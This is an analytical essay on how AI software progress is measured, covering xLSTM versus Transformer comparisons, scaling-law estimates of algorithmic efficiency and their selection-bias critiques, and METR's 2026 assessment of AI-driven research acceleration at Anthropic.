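The compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while the compute for xLSTM's memory grows only in proportion to it. On passages of 8,192 tokens, this allows a larger xLSTM at the same total compute. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size for the most efficient models of both kinds, the points fell close to a single line. So xLSTM may have done better mainly because it was larger, and its advantage should be smaller on shorter passages, where it saves less compute.

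Several of these researchers had developed xLSTM, and both designs used a training recipe derived from xLSTM's. A recipe tuned for Transformers might have narrowed the gap. The study compares xLSTM only with standard dense Transformers, and it measures loss but not benchmark performance.

Other work suggests that recurrent designs cannot fully replace attention. According to *HydraHead* (2026), models that use only linear attention, which is closely related to recurrence, are still limited in copying text exactly and finding details far back in it. These models have to discard some information because their memory has a fixed size, whereas standard attention can look up any earlier token.

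Many developers combine linear attention with full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes several of these hybrids, including Qwen3.5, which has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a hybrid trained more efficiently than Olmo 3, a comparable Transformer, in a controlled large-scale test. It also shows that hybrids can represent some artificial tasks that neither attention nor recurrence can represent alone.

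Attention and recurrence are close to substitutes for predicting ordinary text, but complements for at least some tasks. A researcher who measured only loss might conclude that attention hardly matters in a hybrid model, because a recurrent layer could do almost as well, but a test of exact copying could show that attention matters a great deal.

The date of the comparison matters even more. When the Transformer appeared in 2017, the alternative was the LSTM, which scaled poorly. xLSTM followed in 2024. If developers had to give up Transformers today, pretraining loss might rise only slightly, but that does not reduce what the Transformer contributed in the seven years between. xLSTM is also not entirely independent of the Transformer. Both alternate layers that combine information across tokens with layers that process each token separately. Without the Transformer, researchers might have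 designed xLSTM later or not at all.

### Discoveries that someone else would have made

If another group would have found the same procedure eight months later, the direct effect of discovering it is only the eight months saved. Some of the benefit may last if other researchers build on the procedure during that time. In the extreme case, every later improvement also arrives eight months early, so a field that normally gains one doubling every eight months stays one doubling ahead. The lasting effect then depends on the time saved and the general pace of progress, not on the size of the discovery. A procedure worth ten doublings would leave the same lasting lead as one worth two if someone else would have found either one eight months later.

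We can't observe when a discovery would have been made if the first group hadn't made it, but near-simultaneous discoveries give some idea. In July 2025, Marek and colleagues reported that SGD could compete with Adam at small batch sizes, a finding they shared with a paper Srećković and colleagues had published in June. Marek's group had tested four optimizers at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, so it had probably started before the June paper appeared. If so, the June paper brought the finding forward by about a month.

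That estimate applies only to what the two papers have in common. Marek's group also showed that SGD can work without momentum and worked out how to adjust Adam for small batches. Srećković's group contributed the experiments that separated the direction of an update from its size. Both groups drew on earlier research, including studies that had already found momentum unnecessary with small batches. Many researchers had access to that work, so it is not surprising that two groups combined its findings in the same summer.

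Fast imitation is weaker evidence that someone else would soon have found the same method. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1. But DeepSeek's researchers could see from o1 that long reasoning worked, even though OpenAI had not published its method. That knowledge alone can save a lot of time, because researchers no longer have to wonder whether the idea is worth a large budget. Without o1, R1 might have come much later, so OpenAI probably brought DeepSeek's version forward by at least four months. The gap is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, since another laboratory may have been closer.

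The published record also omits duplicate discoveries. A group that learns another group has published first may abandon its paper, and companies often keep their procedures secret. Two laboratories could be using the same unpublished method without knowing it. In that case, historians would credit the discovery to whoever published it first, even though the publication saved neither laboratory any time.

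### Compute as a cause of discovery

Compute and procedure, treated so far as separate causes, are linked because researchers need compute to find and test new procedures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that more compute lets them run more experiments to check their ideas. Compute therefore improves models directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through better procedures.

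Let E(P, C) be the effective compute, in doublings, of a model trained with procedure P and compute C. When compute grows from C₀ to C₁, researchers' experiments lead them from procedure P₀ to P₁. The total effect splits into two parts:

direct effect = E(P₀, C₁) − E(P₀, C₀)

effect through discovery = E(P₁, C₁) − E(P₀, C₁)

Suppose a laboratory's compute for both training and experiments grows 16-fold, or four doublings, and the extra experiments lead to a new procedure worth two more. The procedure caused two of the six doublings, because the laboratory would lose two by going back to the old procedure. But the growth in compute caused all six, four directly and two through the procedure, because without it the laboratory would have had neither the larger training run nor the new procedure. The shares add up to more than 100% because the procedure's two doublings count toward both causes.

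If the laboratory could have found the procedure with its old compute, the growth in compute had no effect through discovery and caused only four doublings. The division of credit therefore depends on how much compute discoveries need.

Barnett's catalogue provides the most direct evidence. The table gives his estimates for the original papers behind four of the innovations, with hardware converted to H100 equivalents.

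| Innovation | Operations used in experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (a normalisation method) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (software for training across many chips) | Negligible | 50 |

The Transformer is by far the largest improvement in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, yet it was among the discoveries that took the least compute. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do the paper's experiments in about a day. The number of operations is not the only constraint, though. Developing ZeRO required hardly any training, but it did require many chips to check that the software worked across them. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations.

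Among the other innovations, the number of operations used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips cannot explain all of the growth. If these trends continue until 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that require substantial training would use 10²⁴ FLOP.

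Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under a cap on compute. About half used no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. He therefore doubts that caps alone would slow progress much, although caps near the 2028 figures might if experiments keep growing. He draws a similar conclusion about American export controls on chips, since rival countries probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

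These figures measure the compute that researchers used, which may be more or less than they needed. Researchers with large clusters tend to run large experiments, and under a cap they would probably use smaller models and stop unpromising runs sooner. But Barnett counted only experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts, earlier research that a discovery depended on, and later tests in larger models. He also counted every innovation equally, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the gain.

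The later tests could be the most important omission. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute can prevent researchers from discovering scale-dependent improvements as well as benefiting from them. For example, a group limited to runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP would have had little reason to prefer Chinchilla's rule to Kaplan's. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but finding out how much it could do took far larger runs than those in the original paper.

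To measure the effect through discovery directly, researchers would have to give comparable teams different amounts of compute and compare what they find. Human teams are hard to match. AI agents may be better subjects, because an experimenter can start many copies from the same code, as METR did in the NanoGPT speedrun, and vary only their compute budget. Such a test would show how much compute those agents need to make discoveries in small models, but the result might not apply to people working on large ones.

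## What can be inferred from published models alone?

Very few groups could afford to train large models with each generation of training procedures and compare the results. Most estimates of how fast AI software improves therefore come from lists of published models that include each model's release date, training compute and performance.

Researchers use these lists in two ways. Some choose a score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Others fit a scaling law that includes the release date, then calculate how much extra compute would match a year of progress. Both methods measure software progress, because the lists rarely record the quality of the training data.

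### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

Suppose the least compute any model used to reach a given score was 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2020 and 10²¹ FLOP in 2023. The compute required fell eightfold in three years, so it halved every year on average.

Hernandez and Brown used this method to find that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. They retrained most of the published designs themselves, so their study is partly an experiment. They could also split each gain between fewer passes through the training images and less compute per pass.

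| Design | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from less compute per pass | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The total gain depends on how long the first model trained. AlexNet made 90 passes through the images but had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the newer designs, which often made those designs look two to four times more efficient but hardly changed their final accuracy.

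The choice of performance target can matter even more. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that Hernandez and Brown's estimated rate of progress could vary by about a factor of ten between easy and hard targets.

Language models show similar variation. The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, another early Transformer. The published version revised the Megatron-LM figure to 11.7 months.

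Trend lines for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance often run through only a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year.

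The method also tracks the best software at each date, and the best tends to improve as more groups release models. Suppose software quality varies randomly between models, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2, but never improves over time. The best of 5 models will typically be about 2.2 times as efficient as the average model, and the best of 50 about 4.8 times. If the field grew from 5 models a year to 50, its efficiency would appear to double even though no method had improved.

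### A scaling law with a term for time

The second method uses every model on the list, not only the cheapest ones. Ho's 2024 study started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more valuable over time:

L = A/(N · e^(n·t))^α + B/(D · e^(m·t))^β

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and n and m are the rates at which effective parameters and effective data grow when the actual numbers, N and D, stay fixed. The two gains multiply, so a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(n+m).

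Erdil and Besiroglu had introduced a version of this approach for image classification in 2022, using about a hundred published models. In their fit, a year of progress had a coefficient of 0.159 and the natural logarithm of compute had a coefficient of 0.154. A year of progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, close to their published estimate of nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months).

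"Algorithmic progress in computer vision" uses Shapley values to divide up the gains in accuracy. Epoch AI summarises the result as roughly 45% from compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. The shares vary between pairs of models. Algorithms received 71% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but 41% for the improvement from AlexNet to BiT-L, which was trained on more images. The share credited to algorithms can therefore be smaller simply because developers scaled up compute or data faster.

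Ho's study collected more than 400 language models, of which 231 had enough information to use, and measured their loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. In the first version, the fitted rates were about 0.06 a year for parameters and 0.90 a year for data. Together they imply a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, a year and a halving time of just under nine months. The median halving time reported in that version is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

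The researchers could not establish separate rates for parameters and tokens from the data. When they refitted the formula to resampled data, a higher rate for one usually came with a lower rate for the other, so only the combined rate was reasonably stable.

The published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* has somewhat different numbers. Its preferred formula gives a halving time of 6.1 months. Pooling the results of many formulas gives 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The abstract rounds the pooled estimate to about eight months.

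The widely quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extending the trend, not from comparing two models. Nine years at 7.5 months per halving gives 2^14.4, or about 22,000. The calculation covers 2014 to 2023 because the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. Starting in 2012, when the dataset begins, would give about 200,000. Gundlach's total of 3,360 does start in 2012, so it covers two more years than the 22,000 figure it is meant to explain.

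The uncertainty also compounds over time. A halving time of 22.5 months gives a 28-fold gain over nine years, while one of 1.7 months gives a gain of more than 10¹⁹-fold. Ho's group is sceptical of the fastest rates and found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in the data. The group also warns that gains that depend on scale make long extrapolations unreliable.

Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so the study's Shapley analysis attributes most of the gain to larger models and datasets. Epoch AI estimates their share at 60 to 95%, which leaves 5 to 40% for algorithms.

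The study also estimates that the Transformer gave a 9.6-fold gain, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a factor of 352 for the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer at 2023 levels of compute. Ho's formula assumes that both architectures have the same exponents, so it can't capture a difference in slope between them.

Changes in testing may account for some of the measured progress. Models predict text better when they have more of the preceding text, and newer models are usually given longer passages. A rough calculation in the study suggests that the yearly drop in loss from longer passages was 10 to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

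### When compute and time rise together

Developers usually train newer models with more compute, which makes the effects of compute and better software hard to separate. In the extreme case, every model would use exactly four times as much compute as the previous year's model. If the reducible loss then fell by 20% a year, we couldn't tell from the published models alone how much of the fall came from compute and how much from software.

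The answer would depend entirely on the exponent b that the researcher assumed. The annual growth in effective compute is (1/0.8)^(1/b), and dividing that by 4 gives the contribution of software.

| Assumed exponent b | Growth in effective compute per year | Contribution of software per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.15 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

Real lists of published models include some small recent models and some large old ones, which help determine the exponent. But such models are a minority, and they may be unusual in other ways.

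Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their work on a general capability index by measuring the effect of compute separately. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by the same recipe on the same kind of data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points when compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They then subtracted this effect from the capability of the leading models. The remainder rose by 0.297 points a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

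| Generation used to measure the effect of compute | Capability gained per factor of e in compute | Software progress per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) |

The estimates therefore vary widely between generations, which the central estimate of 6 does not show. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best software at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to about 9.

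In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with earlier models trained with more. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the median of Scher's estimates was that the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16-fold each year. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho guesses about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but has little confidence in any precise number. Ho's figure also covers post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

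### Software quality and compute on the same date

Even a long, accurate list of published models can lead to a wrong answer if developers with better software tend to use either more or less compute than other developers. A short calculation shows the direction of the error.

Let S be the quality of a model's software, so that its effective compute is S · C. Suppose that a model released a year later with the same compute has software three times as good. Suppose also that, among models released on the same date, software quality varies with compute to the power d:

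S = 3^t · C^d

The reducible loss is then

R = a · (S · C)^(−b) = a · 3^(−b·t) · C^(−b·(1+d))

A researcher who can't observe S fits a formula with an apparent exponent k and an apparent yearly gain g:

R = a · g^(−k·t) · C^(−k)

The two formulas match if k = b · (1+d) and g^k = 3^b. The apparent yearly gain is therefore

g = 3^(b/k) = 3^(1/(1+d))

With d = 0.5, g is about 2.1. A model with four times as much compute also has software twice as good, so its effective compute is eight times as large. The researcher credits the whole improvement to the fourfold increase in compute, and so overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates how much extra compute would match a year of software progress.

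With d = −0.5, g is 9. Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed score gives the same wrong answer. A year later, a model can reach the old score with a ninth of the compute because its software is nine times as good. But only a factor of 3 comes from the extra year. The other factor of 3 arises because models with less compute have better software in this example.

The error can be larger if the threefold growth refers to the average quality of software across all models. Suppose average compute grows fourfold a year, and a model's software quality relative to the average depends on its compute relative to the average at that date. Then S = 3^t · (C/4^t)^d, where S is the model's software quality, C is its compute, t is time in years, and d is the strength of that dependence. The apparent yearly gain is (3/4^d)^(1/(1+d)).

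| d | Apparent gain if the true gain is 3 at a given amount of compute | Apparent gain if average quality grows threefold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 9 | 36 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

### Whitfill's critique

Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the formula in Ho's 2024 study assumes everyone has equally good software on a given date. In practice, a laboratory can test its methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute or data to use, so software quality can influence the size of the training run.

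Whitfill doesn't claim to know the direction of the bias. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, which would make d positive. But a company with much better methods might not need a huge dataset to beat its competitors, which would make d negative.

To see how large the bias could be, he generated artificial results from the dates and dataset sizes in Ho's data, with true progress set at 45% a year. The usual method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He cautions against taking these exact values seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much software quality varies between developers.

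He also compares Ho's exponent for data, 0.04, with experimental estimates of about 0.37. Experiments keep the procedure fixed, so this kind of selection can't affect them. The rate of progress is the yearly term divided by the exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

That correction would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and shrink the gain over nine years from 22,000-fold to about threefold. In his essay, Ho calls the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

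The factor of nine is probably too large, though. If selection alone explained the gap between the exponents, d would have to be about −0.89, which means that among models of the same date, one with ten times as much data would have software nearly eight times worse. Some developers may compensate for weaker methods with more data, but such a strong relationship across the field is hard to believe.

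Part of the gap may instead arise because the experiments subtract the irreducible loss before estimating the exponent, while Ho's main formula does not. If only a ninth of the loss depends on data, the total loss will respond about a ninth as strongly to more data, even without any selection. Ho's yearly term would shrink by a similar factor, so its ratio to Ho's exponent could still be roughly right, but dividing it by the experimental exponent would give too low a rate.

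Ho's group considered this explanation but doubted it, because adding an irreducible loss to the formula gave similar exponents. This check is not very strong, since the group also found that it could hardly estimate the irreducible loss from its data. The group preferred the explanation that most of its models lie in a range of compute where different scaling laws have similar slopes. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and says the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

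Ho still thinks that software progress of several times a year is likely, partly because different approaches have produced similarly fast rates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because selection affects both main methods in the same direction. The Llama comparison is better evidence because each generation keeps its recipe fixed, so differences in software between laboratories can't distort the measured effect of compute. However, each slope in that comparison comes from only four models.

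Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Researchers could also look for an event that changes how much compute some laboratories use without changing the quality of their software. A delay in chip deliveries might qualify if the affected laboratories didn't respond by working harder on efficiency.

### Missing and misleading records

Many developers don't disclose training compute, so researchers have to estimate it from hardware, training time or model size. Random errors in these estimates weaken the apparent connection between compute and performance, which lowers the fitted exponent and tends to make software progress look faster.

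Some models are also excluded entirely. Ho's 2024 study could use only about 60% of the models it had collected, and the capability index included only models with scores on at least four tests. If developers are more willing to publish details about efficient models, the remaining sample will exaggerate how good software has become.

Distilled models cause a related error because their recorded compute leaves out the compute used by the teacher model. Ho and colleagues removed models known to be distilled before estimating progress from the capability index, but they could not remove models whose developers had kept distillation secret.

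### Three estimates that seem to agree

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Steven Byrnes argues that three similar estimates of progress agree only by coincidence because they describe different things. Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was "maybe ~4x/year", which is a halving every 6 months. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, found about a threefold improvement a year, or a halving every 7.5 months.

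| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet | 1.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Training an image classifier of a given accuracy | 2.5 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining to a given loss on text | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given score on a capability index | 6 |
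| Scher | Training to match an earlier model's capability | 16 |
| Amodei | Developing a model of a given ability | 4 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model of a given quality | 3 |

*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of using models, not of training them. It uses openly released models to reduce the influence of competition on prices, and adjusts for cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks the remaining fall in cost comes mostly from distillation into smaller models. A company can reduce running costs by spending more on training a small model, without any progress in training efficiency, so this estimate can't confirm the other two estimates.

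He attributes Epoch AI's figure mostly to the growing advantage of Transformers in larger models, not to a steady supply of new procedures. But that advantage wouldn't necessarily appear as steady progress in a fitted formula. If everyone had used an unchanged Transformer since 2018, new models would be no better than old ones with the same compute, and a fit to those years would show no progress. The full sample is harder to interpret because it mixes 103 Transformers with 127 other models. In the first version of its study, Ho's group removed the Transformers and still estimated a halving time of 8.8 months, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out zero progress.

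Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and the larger network cuts the share of peak speed they reach from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then write better code and restore the share to 60%. The company might record twice as much hardware and a 1.5-fold software improvement, for a threefold total gain. But the chips perform only twice as many useful operations as before, so multiplying the two figures overstates the gain by half.

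This is a guess about what Amodei meant. His description of progress did include more efficient use of hardware, but he didn't publish a calculation. Byrnes acknowledges that Amodei knows far more than he does about training language models.

Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction to Chinchilla's rule, better learning algorithms have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year. Ho's guess of tenfold every year includes better data and post-training, which Byrnes leaves out. Ho also doubts that new architectures and training algorithms alone could explain his rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would imply a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency, even though the two models have fairly similar designs.

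## How much of the recent acceleration can be traced to a cause?

Published records leave out much of what a developer knows about its own progress, including the scores of unreleased models. In 2026, Anthropic showed much of this information to METR, which wanted to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and, if so, why. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that the company's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the increase.

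### METR's access and main result

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal test scores, training compute, improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and staff use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

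In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The main measurement that is still public uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which follows the method of Ho and colleagues. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

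METR's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and estimates a factor of about 2, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that the team had some internal disagreements.

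METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute than before, but that would explain faster progress only if compute had also started growing faster.

If compute growth did not speed up, everything else must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. Ho and colleagues' analysis of the Llama models allows a rough estimate. By their figures, increasing compute fourfold each year adds 0.23 points a year to their index, and better software adds 0.30. If Anthropic's earlier progress had the same mix, it came to 0.53 points a year. A pace 1.9 times as fast would be 1.01 points a year. Subtracting compute's 0.23 leaves 0.78 for software, about 2.6 times the earlier 0.30. Anthropic's real mix may be quite different.

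### What 80% of an acceleration means

If AI assistance caused 80% of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9, it added 0.72, and the rate without it would have been about 1.18. The percentage most naturally applies to the increase because METR attributes a share of the "acceleration" to AI. Dividing the increase on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same rate, 1.14.

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. In this example, AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of 1.9, or 38%, of current progress. The next table applies the same 80% to METR's wider range.

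| Current rate (earlier rate = 1) | Rate without AI assistance | AI assistance as a share of current progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 38% |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 53% |

The middle column still describes research done with some AI. Anthropic's engineers already used Claude during the earlier period, so any benefit they got from it then is part of the rate of 1. The calculation removes only the extra help they have had since.

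### Did progress really speed up?

A slow earlier period would make recent progress look like a large acceleration. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than those of its rivals.

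Anthropic may also have been catching up. The best score in the industry began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is only a month after METR's comparison period begins. Suppose the industry was then gaining 14 points a year and Anthropic only 10. If Anthropic now gains 19, it has sped up 1.9-fold compared with its own past but only about 1.4-fold compared with the industry's. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

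The philosopher Toby Ord objects instead that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and has now risen by 19. If 5 of the 19 points came from one unusually large run, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate.

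This contradicts METR's finding about compute less directly than it may seem to, because compute can grow at a steady average rate over several years and still arrive in uneven steps. A large step early in a one-year series can change the slope of that series. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair account of how METR reached its view, but outsiders can't use the redacted evidence to check Ord's point.

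Much of the public case also rests on models that outsiders cannot test. METR included three unreleased models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These models continue the faster trend after Mythos, which makes it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this argument is still possible with public models alone.

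METR also varied its statistical methods, the tests and the selection of models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez reports that almost every version stayed close to 2. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of formula but less so about the earlier period, since most versions presumably use the same scores from those years.

The index covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so a developer that puts more effort into it could raise the index faster without its models improving as much at messier work. METR says that its estimate may be too high for this reason. The index could also miss real progress. Improvement on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even as AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The finding of a doubling therefore applies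 to well-specified tasks, and there is no comparable measurement for other work.

Some acceleration seems likely. The comparison with other developers and Ord's adjustment each reduce it to about 1.4, but neither removes it.

### Could something other than AI have caused it?

METR attributes the acceleration to AI assistance partly by ruling out other causes. Apart from training compute, it considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs. In Rodriguez's summary, these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted, because their effects should fade, while AI assistance should grow as the models improve. METR does think AI's contribution has been growing.

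The timing also fits with AI being a cause. The acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If they did, the starting date is weak evidence for AI's role, because the acceleration would have begun around then anyway.

The effect of a research breakthrough may not fade quickly, either. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with other models and found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The industry's 90% acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. This suggests that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress for a long time, even when AI does little of the research. METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency and may have had good grounds for ruling out this explanation in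 2026, but the published evidence is not enough to rule it out.

Another possible cause is the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains a finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand it. Researchers who produce more ideas with AI's help need more compute to test them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

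software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. For labour alone to double software progress, it must become 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as productive. If R&D compute grows at the same rate as labour, each needs only to double.

In that second case, doubling labour alone would raise the pace to 2^0.55, or 1.46 times its original level, so AI would account for 46% of the increase. This agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below 50%, but only if we count labour first. If we count compute first, doubling it would raise the pace to 1.37 times the original level, and AI would add the remaining 63% of the increase. AI's Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 55%. Because labour and compute are complements, no single percentage describes what each contributed.

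The formula also doesn't show why Anthropic bought the extra compute. If it did so only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the productivity gain, and AI caused the whole doubling. But Anthropic might have bought the compute anyway. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, and a company growing that fast can pay for many more experiments whether or not AI helps to run them. Tadepalli and METR could therefore both be right about AI's share if they make different assumptions about what would have happened without AI.

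Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that limit R&D compute. In the example, a rule that held this compute to its old trend would cut the pace from 2 to 1.46, even if AI had been the original reason for buying more of it.

### Why researchers' own estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects than the index implies. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold increase in labour would make software progress almost four times as fast without any extra compute, compared with the rough figure of 2.6 derived earlier.

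METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The answers also concern the newest model, which may not have been in use long enough to help improve the models in the index.

METR's own trials give another reason for caution. In the first, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI tools than without them, according to METR's summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had expected a cut of 38 to 39%.

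The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, but it tested older tools, so it doesn't show that AI slows people down today. METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, paid $50 an hour. By then, so many developers relied on AI that the trial no longer worked well, because it tended to miss the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI.

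For example, a developer might have ten one-hour tasks, four of which would take half as long with AI. With AI, all ten take eight hours, a saving of 20%. But if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, the trial covers only the other six and measures no saving. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models probably speed developers up, but that its method could no longer give a reliable figure.

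Records of work avoid some of the problems of self-reports, but they have to be converted into estimates of research progress. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

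METR (2026) worked out in July what the eightfold increase would mean if the new code were as good as the old. With a standard economic formula, and researchers who had spent half their time coding, total output per researcher rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

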